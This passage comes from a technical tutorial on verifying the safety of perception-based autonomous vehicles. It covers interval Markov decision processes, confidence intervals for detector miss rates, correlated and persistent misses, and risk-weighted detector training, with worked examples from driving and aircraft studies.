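The next step is to put the intervals into a Markov decision process that models the whole vehicle. A Markov decision process is a list of states and the possible moves from each one. Some moves happen by chance, with stated probabilities, and others are choices with no assigned probability.

For the braking car, each state is a cell covering a small range of distances and speeds. Whether the detector misses the obstacle is random. The car's exact distance and speed within its cell are unknown, and two cars in the same cell can end up in different cells a moment later. The model therefore lists every cell the car could reach without assigning probabilities to them.

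An ordinary Markov decision process needs exact probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys versions that allow a set of possible values instead. One of these, the interval Markov decision process, gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. PRISM, which Cleaveland and colleagues used for their braking study, is a model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a stated property. Its *Autonomous drone* tutorial gives probabilities estimated with confidence intervals as an example of when to use interval models.

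Let W(s) be the lowest probability of avoiding a collision from cell s. It is 0 in a collision and 1 once the car has stopped safely. Everywhere else,

W(s) = the minimum, over m from L(s) to U(s), of m W_miss + (1 − m) W_detect.

Here L(s) and U(s) are the widened limits on the miss probability, and W_miss and W_detect are the lowest values of W among the cells the car could enter after a miss and after a detection. The checker applies this formula to every cell repeatedly until the values settle. The formula is linear in m, so the minimum is always at one end of the interval. If a miss leads to a safety probability of 0.4, a detection leads to 0.95, and m lies between 0.1 and 0.25, the lowest value is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. A second calculation takes maxima instead of minima and gives the upper end of the range. The queries in PRISM's *Property Specification* let the user minimise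 or maximise over the open choices and over the intervals separately.

The checker may use a different m each time the car passes through the same bin. This can widen the range, but it also covers detectors whose miss probability varies within the interval from moment to moment. For bins without misses, a lower limit of exactly zero has to be replaced with a tiny positive number, because the definition used in the braking study requires the lower limit of any possible event to be above zero.

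### The theorem and its main assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the real system's probability of avoiding a collision lies between the checker's minimum and maximum. Here α is the total error shared among the bins. The theorem has two stated conditions:

- The model of the controller and the vehicle's motion includes every cell the vehicle could actually enter.
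- In every bin, δ is at least as large as the true difference between the highest and lowest detection probabilities.

The guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. "With 95% confidence, the chance of no collision is at least 0.3" means that the data-gathering procedure gives a correct range at least 95% of the time, and that if this range is correct, at least 30% of journeys end without a collision. Collecting more data narrows the range but doesn't improve the detector or raise the true chance of no collision.

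The condition on δ is the weak point, because the trials in a bin do not directly show how much the detection probability varies within it. Cleaveland and colleagues interpret the condition to mean that some logistic curve matches the true probabilities. They report that it largely held in their studies and leave a theoretical investigation to later work. But even a truly logistic detector could violate the condition, because the fitted slope has error. If that slope is slightly too shallow, every δ near the middle of the curve is slightly too small.

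The problem is worse when the miss probability changes suddenly. In the aircraft example, it could jump from 0.1 to 1 where the intruder leaves the field of view. A logistic curve spreads that jump over many metres, so a narrow bin that crosses the edge might be widened by only 0.1 when the jump requires 0.9. The analyst knows the field of view from geometry and can put a bin boundary at its edge or calculate that part separately, as described earlier.

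The theorem also applies only to the conditions in which the analyst ran the trials. To check the intervals in a new environment, Peper and colleagues treat all probabilities as equally likely, update them with new trials, and calculate the chance that the new environment's true probabilities lie inside the old intervals. If an old interval for the miss probability runs from 0 to 0.024, one miss in 100 new trials would leave a 70% chance that the new environment's miss probability lies inside it, and five misses would leave about 4%.

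The summary for the whole system is the median of these chances over all states, because states with little new data would otherwise dominate. The check is more useful state by state, since the median can look acceptable even when the intervals have failed in every state where the car needs to brake.

### The CARLA braking study

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, with a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a YOLOv11 network as the detector. The perception data were the 181,000 frames mentioned earlier. They came from 500 approaches, each starting about 210 metres from the Prius and driven at a constant 6 metres per second.

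They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of those runs, so it avoided a collision 34% of the time, with a 95% interval from 30% to 38%. They compared this with the ranges from four models, each built with several bin widths:

| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the observed safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Observed rate in each bin, with no interval | Never |
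| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals from the logistic fit | Not with small bins |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals with widening | At every bin width |

The model without intervals still produced a range, because it left some choices in the vehicle's motion open, but that range never contained the true value. The full method's range contained the true value at every bin width, though its developers call the ranges "quite conservative" when the bins are large.

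For example, the artificial detector's detection probability falls from 0.73 at 25 metres to 0.27 at 45 metres. A single bin covering that range needs its interval widened by 0.46 on each side, so the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.96 however much data there is. It will almost certainly contain the true probability, but it is so wide that it is nearly useless.

The braking test was also easy in some respects. The system crashed two times out of three, so 500 runs were enough to measure its safety fairly well. The study does not show how narrow the range would be for a system that crashes once in a million journeys, where even a slightly wider range could multiply the estimated risk many times.

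The worked fit in the previous section shows how the logistic intervals can fail. At 400 metres, where the detector missed 10 aircraft out of 100, the plain logistic curve's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. If the true miss probability is 0.095, as the curve with a floor estimates, the interval excludes it. Ten times as much data with the same pattern would narrow the interval to between 0.042 and 0.058, around the same wrong value.

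This happens because the trials at the other four distances constrain the curve's slope and midpoint so tightly that the model allows little variation in the estimate at 400 metres. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses only the 100 trials at that distance and runs from 0.049 to 0.176, which includes 0.095. The full method still uses the logistic curve to widen its interval, but an error in the curve affects only the interval's width, not its centre.

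### Frames from the same run

The Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent trials, but the 181,000 frames from 500 drives are not independent, for the reasons given earlier. The drives averaged about 360 frames each, and the camera moved only about 60 centimetres between consecutive frames.

With 5-metre bins there would be 42 bins, each holding about 4,300 frames, with eight or nine from every drive. If a bin had no misses, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.0017. But if the detector either sees the car in all of a drive's frames within a bin or misses it in all of them, the bin holds only 500 independent results, and the correct limit is 0.015, almost nine times as high. With a more moderate correlation of 0.3, the effective-sample-size formula given earlier reduces the 4,300 frames to about 1,300, and the limit is roughly 0.006.

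The ranges in the CARLA study were wide enough that they could easily have held in the braking test despite an error of this size, so their success there is not evidence that the frames were independent.

One remedy is to resample whole drives, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 500 drives at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, keeps every frame of each drive drawn, and recalculates the miss rate in the bin. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling single frames would repeat the mistake of treating frames from the same drive as independent.

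The difference can be large. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) used 27,000 trials from 704 videos to test models that predict how a video continues. Resampling whole videos made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so in the worst case those 27,000 trials carried about as much information as 6,000 independent ones. In medical imaging, *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) takes the same precaution, resampling 273 video sequences to check results from 681 colonoscopy images.

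If no drive contains a miss, no resample will either, and the interval will contain only zero. Resampling is also hard to combine with the union bound. With 42 bins, each end of the interval must cut off about 0.06% of the resamples, or six out of 10,000, so the analyst needs many more repetitions. Even then, the confidence level is only approximate, and the theorem requires an exact one.

A cruder method avoids both problems. For each bin, the analyst picks one frame at random from each drive and discards the rest. If the drives are independent, the 500 remaining results are too, and the Clopper-Pearson formula applies exactly. When only an overall rate is available, the analyst can use the number of independent units in the formula instead of the number of results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, has 670 answers to 52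 prompts and computes the interval as if there were 52 answers.

None of these methods can make up for a lack of variety in the runs. All 500 drives approached the same red Prius, so even a perfect interval describes only how often the detector misses that car. An analyst who wants a bound for parked cars in general needs data from many different cars, and must treat each car, rather than each drive, as the independent unit.

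### Bounding the size of errors instead

A different approach bounds how large the perception error can be. It suits systems that estimate a number, such as the car's position, where every estimate is slightly wrong. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, compute a separate bound for each region of the state space:

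1. Record many complete runs of the system, with the true and estimated values at every step.
2. For each run that enters region i, find the largest error it makes there.
3. Sort these largest errors. With N runs and an allowed error α_i, the bound η_i is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − α_i), rounded up.
4. Choose the α_i so that they add up to the total allowed error α.

If a total α of 0.05 is split equally among seven regions and all 1,500 runs visit the region, the bound is the tenth-largest of the 1,500 values. By the union bound again, a new run will stay within the bounds of all seven regions with probability at least 0.95. Another program computes every state the system could reach if its errors stay within these bounds, and checks that none is unsafe.

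This method needs no correction for correlated frames, because each run contributes only one number per region. The frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, and only the runs have to be comparable.

Geng and colleagues compared the new method with an earlier one that sets a separate bound for each moment in time. They first tested both on a simulated car that climbs a hill and estimates its position from blurred pictures. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, against 5.51 for the best result from the time-based method. The new bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs and the old ones in 94.2%, but the safety computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The new method had almost no advantage on a small racing car with LiDAR, where the reachable area was 2.46 square metres, compared with 2.47 for the old method.

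A bound on error size does not work well for misses. For a yes-or-no detector, the error in each frame is either 0 or 1, so the largest error in a run is 1 if the run contains a single miss. If more than a small share of runs have a miss in some region, the bound there is 1. The safety program must then allow for the possibility that the detector misses in every frame and the car never brakes. The miss probability measures how often misses happen, which the bound does not.

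The two methods also differ in how small a risk they can establish. The regional bounds allow a violation with probability α, so proving a risk below one in 10,000 over seven equal regions would take about 70,000 runs through each. An interval Markov decision process can establish a small risk with less data by combining the probabilities of many separate misses, but only if it models successive misses correctly. The next section discusses this condition.

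A new controller steers the vehicle through different states, so the old runs no longer resemble the new ones. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this can invalidate a conformal guarantee, while a probability tied to each state stays the same. The probability stays the same only if the state captures whatever the new controller changes, such as the tilt of the camera under hard braking.

A detector that reports an obstacle's position as well as its presence needs both an interval for the chance that it misses the obstacle and a limit on the position error when the obstacle is detected.

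## Misses that last over several frames

The miss probability m(s) describes a single frame, but a collision usually takes a run of misses that lasts until no manoeuvre can avoid the hazard. The risk therefore depends on how misses cluster in time as well as on how often they occur.

The simplest way to find the probability of a run is to multiply. If the vehicle passes through the states s₁ to s_k, then

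P(k misses in a row) = m(s₁) × m(s₂) × … × m(s_k).

This is correct if misses are independent given the states, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the probability of a miss in the next. Corso and colleagues make this assumption when they draw each miss at random with a probability that depends only on the current state. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) expresses it as a formula in which the probability of a whole simulated drive is a product with one perception term per frame. The formula allows for dependence that comes from the state. For example, a distant aircraft is hard to see in two successive frames, so m(s) will be high in both. The formula fails when something outside the state affects several frames at once.

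A miss rate does not measure how misses cluster in time. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, point out that a detector could miss an object in 500 out of 1,000 frames through one long failure or through 100 failures of five frames each. The rate is 0.5 in both cases, but the danger is very different. Yet their crash-rate model treats every frame as a new situation. In 1.4 hours of LiDAR recordings they found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives 12 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but the arithmetic gives errors per hour), and the model then predicts a serious crash every 25 minutes. Counting the three failures as three events would lengthen that interval to about 2.4 hours. The frame-by-frame treatment therefore overstates the risk here, although multiplying frame probabilities usually understates it by much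 more.

### Misses that persist

For the earlier detector with a 1% miss rate at 20 images a second, independence gave a full second of misses a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Now suppose that the overall miss rate is still 1%, but misses come in gaps that last 10 frames on average. A two-state Markov chain describes this behaviour. In each frame the object is either detected or missed, and the probability of switching depends only on which of the two it was in the frame before. Gaps average 10 frames if each missed frame has a 0.9 chance of leading to another. The probability of a one-second run is then

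0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014.

| Misses in a row | Independent frames | Gaps averaging 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0014 |

In this model, a new gap starts in 0.1% of frames, and 13.5% of gaps last at least 20 frames, or one second. A gap that long therefore starts about once every six minutes.

The calculation that assumes independent misses also depends unreasonably on the camera's frame rate. At 40 images a second, a one-second run requires 40 misses, so its probability falls to 10⁻⁸⁰ even though the scene hasn't changed. In the Markov model, the average half-second gap is now 20 frames long, and the probability of a one-second run is 0.01 × 0.95³⁹, which is still about 0.0014.

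### A hidden condition that lasts

Misses can also run together because of a condition that the model leaves out. Suppose that half of all encounters happen in clear air, where the detector misses the intruder in 10% of frames, and half in haze, where it misses 50%. Frames within an encounter are otherwise independent. The average miss rate is 0.3, so multiplying gives 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 for five straight misses. But haze does not come and go between frames, so the true probability is

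0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0156,

more than six times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the hazy encounters. Each miss is also evidence of haze. After one miss, the chance that the encounter is hazy rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance of another miss rises from 0.3 to 0.43.

The same thing happens with any mixture of conditions. Let m_c be the miss probability in condition c, and m its average over all conditions. For k of 2 or more, the curve xᵏ bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at x = m:

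m_cᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k mᵏ⁻¹ (m_c − m).

Averaging both sides over the conditions removes the last term, because the average of m_c is m. This leaves

average of m_cᵏ ≥ mᵏ,

with equality only if the miss probability is the same in every condition. For two frames, the difference between the sides is the variance of m_c.

This derivation assumes a fixed state. When the state changes, the inequality still holds if the conditions that are harder in one state are also harder in the others. Otherwise, multiplying the average miss probabilities can overstate the risk. Suppose haze gives a miss probability of 0.5 at long range and 0.1 at short range, glare does the reverse, and the two are equally common. The detector then misses at both ranges with probability 0.05, while multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

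Aircraft type is a real example of a lasting condition. The X-Plane detector's miss rates, given earlier, differ for Cessnas, King Airs and Boeing 737s. If the three types are equally common and nothing else varies, the probability of five straight misses is about 3.5 in 100,000. Using the average miss rate of 9.0% for all three would give only 0.6 in 100,000.

In the worst condition, the detector never detects the hazard. If 1% of encounters occur in that condition, the chance of missing the hazard in every frame is at least 1%, no matter how many frames there are.

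Recorded sequences can show which kind of clustering is present. In the Markov example, the correlation between misses in two frames falls with the distance between them, from 0.90 for neighbours to 0.12 at 20 frames and 0.005 at 50. In the haze example, it is 0.19 at any distance within an encounter. A real detector may combine both patterns, so that the correlation falls quickly and then levels off above zero.

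### Setting the length of gaps

A Markov chain needs only two numbers, the long-run miss rate m and the mean gap length D in frames. The switching probabilities follow from them:

- from missed to detected: 1/D
- from detected to missed: m/((1 − m)D)

For m = 0.01 and D = 10, these are 0.1 and about 0.001.

Separate images are enough to estimate m, but estimating D requires labelled video that follows the same object from frame to frame. The precision of the estimate of D depends on the number of gaps, not the number of frames. In the example, 100,000 frames would contain only about 100 gaps, which gives D a standard error of about one frame. If D is one frame lower or higher, the probability of a one-second run becomes 0.0011 or 0.0016.

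Piazzoni and colleagues used such chains in their 2020 driving tests. They connected the Apollo driving software to a simulator and had the car follow another vehicle along a straight road to a red light. The vehicle ahead averaged 7, 10 or 15 metres per second. They varied the detection rate from 0 to 100% and the average time in each state up to 10 seconds, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

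The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. A detector with a higher detection rate could therefore be the more dangerous one if its misses lasted longer.

The zone models that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted to real data in 2023 are chains of the same kind. In the earlier example of a zone with a 20% miss rate, gaps last five frames on average, and the probability of five straight misses is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.08. If misses were independent from frame to frame, it would be 0.0003.

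A two-state chain has the same chance of recovering in every frame, so it cannot represent a detector that flickers often and occasionally fails for a long time. If 90% of gaps last one frame and 10% last 91 frames, the mean is 10, as before. One gap in ten then lasts at least 60 frames, but a chain fitted to that mean would predict one in 500.

### Models with memory

A hidden Markov model can represent both flickering and long failures. It adds an unobserved condition, such as glare, that tends to last for many frames, and it uses a different miss probability when that condition is present. For example, a detector might miss 5% of frames without glare and 80% with it. A single detection during glare doesn't mean the glare has ended, so the next frame is still likely to be a miss. A two-state chain would return to its low miss probability after that one detection.

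The analyst can fit such a model without labelling the glare, because the pattern of hits and misses indicates when it was probably present. But the recordings must be long enough to include many changes of condition. Piazzoni and colleagues list more elaborate models of the same kind, including an autoregressive hidden Markov model and a recurrent generative network. Both model how errors in an object's reported position and size develop over time. They were fitted to private driving data, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with other models. In control theory, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats sudden switches, or "stochastic jumping", as one of three kinds of perception error to analyse, along with measurement noise and bounded bias.

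Another form of memory lets each error raise the rate of later ones. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model perception as a series of stages, in which an error in one stage can cause errors in the next. With a single upstream module, the downstream error rate at time t is

λ₀ + Σ α exp(−β(t − t_j)),

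where the sum runs over the upstream errors at earlier times t_j. The constant λ₀ is the rate of errors that the stage makes by itself, α is the size of the jump after an upstream error, and β is how quickly the effect fades.

Pan and colleagues tested the model in a driving simulator. They injected errors into a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, then predicted the errors of the stage that combines their outputs to locate objects. Each run lasted 200 seconds, with the first 180 for fitting and the last 20 for testing. When they injected errors throughout, the model did about as well as Poisson models, in which errors do not trigger one another. When they injected errors only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200, it predicted the number of errors much better than the Poisson models did. This second test put a constant-rate model at a disadvantage, because errors were injected during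 less than half of the fitting period but throughout the test period.

The equations cover errors that spread from one stage to the next, but each stage's own errors occur at a constant rate. The model would need another term, based on the detector's past misses, to represent a detector whose misses cluster in consecutive frames.

### Sampling encounters instead of frames

If the analyst can name the lasting condition, a simpler remedy works without video. The analyst fits a miss probability m(s, c) that includes the condition c, draws c once at the start of each simulated encounter, and keeps it fixed throughout. Misses in different frames can then be treated as independent given s and c. The method requires only a record of the condition in each trial, which a simulator provides automatically, and an estimate of how common each condition is in service. The analyst averages over conditions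 only after computing the risk of the whole encounter under each one.

If the condition is unknown, the analyst needs several frames from each encounter. Two frames per encounter are enough to estimate the mean and variance of m_c, but not the probability of a longer run of misses. In the haze example, m_c has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, and the probability of five straight misses is 0.016, while a beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.026.

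Running the detector on whole sequences avoids these assumptions. In the aircraft example, the analyst would render complete encounters, keeping the intruder's type and the weather fixed while the background changes as the aircraft move. The ownship would not manoeuvre to avoid the intruder before first detecting it, so a straight-line encounter contains the right images up to that moment, and the analyst can find the time of first detection from sequences rendered in advance. Anything later depends on the manoeuvre, so simulating it requires running the detector in the loop.

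The drawback is that this takes many images. The 10,000 images in the 2022 study would make only 250 encounters of 40 frames each. Even if the detector found the intruder in time in every encounter, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure would be about 1.2%.

### A detection function for correlated observations

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, designed their detection function with correlated observations in mind. Their system, CORE, keeps a mobile robot away from hazards that depend on context, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Every few seconds, a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text, names the hazards in view. The detection function d(r) gives the probability that one such look finds a hazard at distance r. (The paper writes this function as m, the letter used here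 for misses.)

A hazard that is hard to see in one look will probably be hard to see in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues deal with this in two steps:

1. They set aside the worst contexts, in which the model cannot see the hazard at all, and give them a share γ of the total allowed risk δ.
2. For the remaining contexts, they lower d(r) to allow for correlation between looks.

If looks are independent, their miss probabilities multiply, so k looks from the same distance r all miss the hazard with probability (1 − d(r))ᵏ, where d(r) is the probability of detecting it in one look. By the paper's theorem, if the robot gathers enough looks as it moves, the probability that it ever enters an unsafe area is at most δ.

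On 100 calibration images, the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. The safety calculation uses a lower figure of 75% and allows for three looks while the robot covers four metres at up to 0.35 metres per second. These figures give a guarantee that 90% of trips would be safe.

The guarantee makes little allowance for correlation. If the 85% means 85 images out of 100, its 95% confidence interval extends down to 76%, so sampling error alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The main text says γ receives a third of the allowed risk, but the appendix sets γ to zero for this guarantee and calls the assumption "not conservative".

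The appendix also gives the opposite extreme, in which all the failures come from contexts where the model never detects the hazard. Further looks then do not help, so the guarantee covers only 75% of trips and the failure rate stays at 25%. With the same detection rate but independent looks, all three would miss only 0.25³ = 1.6% of the time.

In simulation, the robot stayed safe in 28 of 30 trials that steered it towards a hazard (93%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 99%). A real robot succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. In the simulated failures caused by the vision-language model, the model identified the hazard in later looks, but too late to stop the robot.

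### Trackers and filters

Most vehicles act on the output of a tracker, which links detections over time and keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a driving system whose tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row.

How much the tracker helps depends on how long the gaps last. With a 1% miss rate and independent frames, the probability of nine straight misses is 10⁻¹⁸, so the tracker would almost never lose an object. With the same miss rate but gaps averaging 10 frames, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁸ = 0.0043, so the tracker only reduces the share of frames in which the system misses the object from 1% to 0.43%.

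Losing track of an object can cause a crash even when the detector detects it in every frame. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian walking across the road, with perfect detection but a chance in each frame that the system would treat the pedestrian as a new object. As that chance approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict that their paths would cross and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions were fairly harmless when the car followed another vehicle, because that vehicle was always directly ahead.

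A tracker also makes the perception error depend on history. Whether the car is aware of an object depends on the last nine frames, so a function of the current state alone cannot give the right probability. Corso and colleagues assume that perception has no memory. They acknowledge that this restricts their method when a system filters its measurements over time, and they leave the problem to future work.

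For a simple tracker, the analyst can restore the missing information by adding to the state a count of the frames since the last detection. A counter with ten values would enlarge the 2022 aircraft grid from about 108,000 points to about a million, which is still manageable. The counter corrects only for the tracker's memory, so the raw misses must still be independent given the state, or the state must also include whatever links them. Filters that estimate speed are harder because each of their internal estimates is a continuous number that adds another dimension to the grid.

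### From missed frames to a hazardous sequence

Salay and colleagues give a method for working out which sequences of misses are dangerous and how likely they are. It forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For each hazardous situation, they split the crash probability into three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous sequence | situation) × P(crash | both).

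They then split the middle factor by viewing condition, such as crowded or uncrowded scenes. For each condition, a "linking expression" converts the miss rate per frame into the probability of the dangerous sequence.

Their case study is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour, with a LiDAR detector running at 10 frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker covers the first nine missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent with probability p, the linking expression is the binomial probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames:

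Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, with l running from 14 to 55.

C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose which l of the 55 frames are misses. The misses do not have to be consecutive, and the study cautiously assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash.

| Scene | Test frames | Observed miss rate | Upper bound on p | P(14 or more misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
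| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives a total of about one in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, despite their lower observed miss rate, because that rate was estimated from only 67 frames.

Because the calculation requires many misses, it magnifies any error in p. Salay and colleagues computed their upper bounds with a normal approximation, which is unreliable for three misses in 67 frames. The exact Clopper-Pearson limit at the same 99% confidence is about 15%, which raises the probability for crowded scenes from 0.002 to about 0.036.

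The figure in the table depends even more on the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. If the uncrowded miss rate were 6.7% but gaps in detection averaged 10 frames, the chance of a 14-frame gap during the approach would be about 8%, thousands of times the figure in the table. The study measured misses frame by frame, so its data do not show how long the gaps were.

Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat misses of typical cars as independent between frames, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to miss it in every later frame. They suggest separate linking expressions for the two groups. Errors caused by rain could likewise be independent between frames, while those caused by a car's reflective surface would persist.

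Even a small group of unusual cars could account for most of the dangerous sequences. Suppose the detector never sees 1% of stopped cars and misses the rest in 4.2% of frames. The average miss rate would still be 5.2%, as observed in uncrowded scenes. But the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1%, about 100 times the study's total.

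## Using the fitted model to compute risk

Engineers have used fitted miss probabilities to find out how much harm a single miss does, how often a rare crash would happen, and how good a detector has to be. In each case, m(s) replaces the camera and detector in the closed loop. The calculations below treat misses as independent given the state, despite the problems described in the previous section.

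### The risk of a single miss

Corso and colleagues build a Markov decision process, the same kind of model as in the braking study. The controller is fixed, so the action in each state is, unusually, the perception error ε, with probabilities from the fitted model. They can then calculate what follows if the detector misses in state s and afterwards performs as usual.

A small example shows the method. Suppose a camera gets two looks at an intruder. It misses with probability 0.4 at the first look and 0.2 at the second, and one detection is enough to prevent a collision. A collision costs 1 and anything else costs 0, so the expected cost equals the collision probability, a special case that *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out. The calculation starts at the end:

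1. At the second look, a miss leads to a collision (risk 1) and a detection prevents it (risk 0). An aircraft that reaches this look without having seen the intruder therefore has a risk of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
2. At the first look, a miss leads to the second look, so it carries a risk of 0.2. A detection carries none.
3. Before either look, the total risk is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08.

The total is the product of the two miss probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) multiplies probabilities in the same way for aircraft that exchange position messages. In encounters that would barely break the separation limit, the chance of failing to detect the conflict in time falls from 0.319% to 0.025% when the system looks seven seconds ahead instead of five.

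The backward method also works when one detection is not enough and the outcome depends on when each detection comes. In the aircraft study, the cost depends on the height difference when horizontal separation runs out:

cost = 150 − |h| at τ = 0, and 0 at every earlier step.

Aircraft at the same height cost 150, and the scale stops at 0 for aircraft 150 metres apart. Corso and colleagues divide it into 50 levels and store a probability for each level, which gives a full distribution of future cost for every state and error. The algorithm, called distributional dynamic programming, has three steps:

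1. At τ = 0, set the cost of each grid state from its height difference.
2. Move back one second. For each state and each error, look up the controller's command, find the states it could lead to, and combine their cost distributions.
3. Repeat until τ = 41.

In symbols, the probability that the final cost is c, after error ε in state s, is

P(c | s, ε) = Σ T(s′ | s, u) [m(s′) P(c | s′, 1) + (1 − m(s′)) P(c | s′, 0)],

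where u is the controller's command, T is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The vertical rate changes with the command and also by a random 0.5 metres per second, up or down, with probability 0.1 each. This allows for effects such as a slow pilot response. With 41 looks there are about two trillion possible sequences of hits and misses, but the backward pass covers them all without listing any of them.

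Corso and colleagues then average over vertical rate and previous action so that the result depends only on h, τ and ε. They take the weights from simulations in which the camera never misses. This may understate the harm of a late miss, because an aircraft that has detected the intruder all along is probably already climbing or descending, while one whose camera has missed it so far is still flying level.

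### Conditional value at risk

The fitted m(s) describes the old detector, and the new one that the engineers are about to train will make different errors. Corso and colleagues allow for this mismatch by averaging only the worse outcomes. Their measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance. For a random cost X and a level α between 0 and 1,

- VaR_α(X) is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least α;
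- CVaR_α(X) is the average of X given that X is at least VaR_α(X).

At α = 0.9, CVaR is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. At α = 0 it is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible cost. (The paper at one point calls it the average of the worst "α-fraction", but by its own formula the fraction is 1 − α.) The risk function is the CVaR of the future cost:

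ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α of the cost after error ε in state s.

The formula above can be wrong when the cost takes only a few values. After a miss at the first look in the example, the cost is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The worst half of outcomes consists of 20 percentage points of collisions and 30 of safe passes, so its average cost is 0.4. But VaR at α = 0.5 is 0, and every cost is at least 0, so the formula averages all outcomes and gives 0.2. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) states that the formula is right when the cumulative distribution is continuous at the VaR. Otherwise the analyst has to average the VaR over all levels beyond α. With 50 cost levels, the discrepancy should usually be smaller than in this example.

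### Where a detection matters most

A weight for each state measures how much a perception error there would add to the risk:

w_α(s) = (the largest ρ_α(s, ε) over all errors ε) − ρ_α(s, 0).

The quantity w is the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error. For a detector that can only hit or miss, w is normally ρ_α(s, 1) − ρ_α(s, 0). In the two-look example with α = 0, w is 0.2 at the first look and 1 at the second.

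A dangerous state can have a low weight. If the aircraft are at the same height one second before they meet, they will collide whether or not the camera detects the intruder, so the weight w is close to zero. In the aircraft study, the weights are highest in states that leave just enough time to avoid the collision if the detector finds the intruder at once.

The weight also leaves out how often the aircraft reaches a state. In the example, w is five times as high at the second look as at the first, but the aircraft reaches the second look without a detection only 40% of the time. Lowering the first miss probability by 0.1 would cut the total risk by 0.02, and lowering the second by 0.1 would cut it by 0.04. The second look is therefore worth twice as much improvement as the first, not five times. For α = 0, a small change in the miss probability of one state changes the total risk by

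(probability of reaching s) × w(s) × (change in m(s)).

A very high α can make the weights useless. Suppose the aircraft needed both detections to escape. After a detection at the first look, the worst case is still that the detector misses at the second and the aircraft collide. Near α = 1, the risk is therefore 1 with or without the first detection, and w is 0. Corso and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a drop in performance at high α in a smaller experiment, in which a controller had to balance a pendulum using camera images. Networks trained with a risk term kept the pendulum upright for 492 of 500 time steps at the best setting of α but only 391 at the highest. Networks with ordinary training kept it upright for 234.

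### Training a detector with the weights

Corso and colleagues used the risk function to retrain the aircraft detector in two ways. In one, they drew states at random, kept each with probability proportional to w(s), and rendered a training image for each state they kept. Most of the 10,000 training images therefore came from states where a miss does harm.

The other changed the training loss. If p̂ is YOLOv5's confidence score for a candidate, the new loss adds a multiple of

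p̂ ρ_α(s, 0) + (1 − p̂) ρ_α(s, 1).

Raising p̂ lowers this term at a rate of w(s). In the two-look example, a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at the first look and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 at the second, so training has a stronger effect on confidence at the second. A simple hit-or-miss term would not work because training relies on the term's slope, and a hit-or-miss term is flat except where the confidence crosses the threshold.

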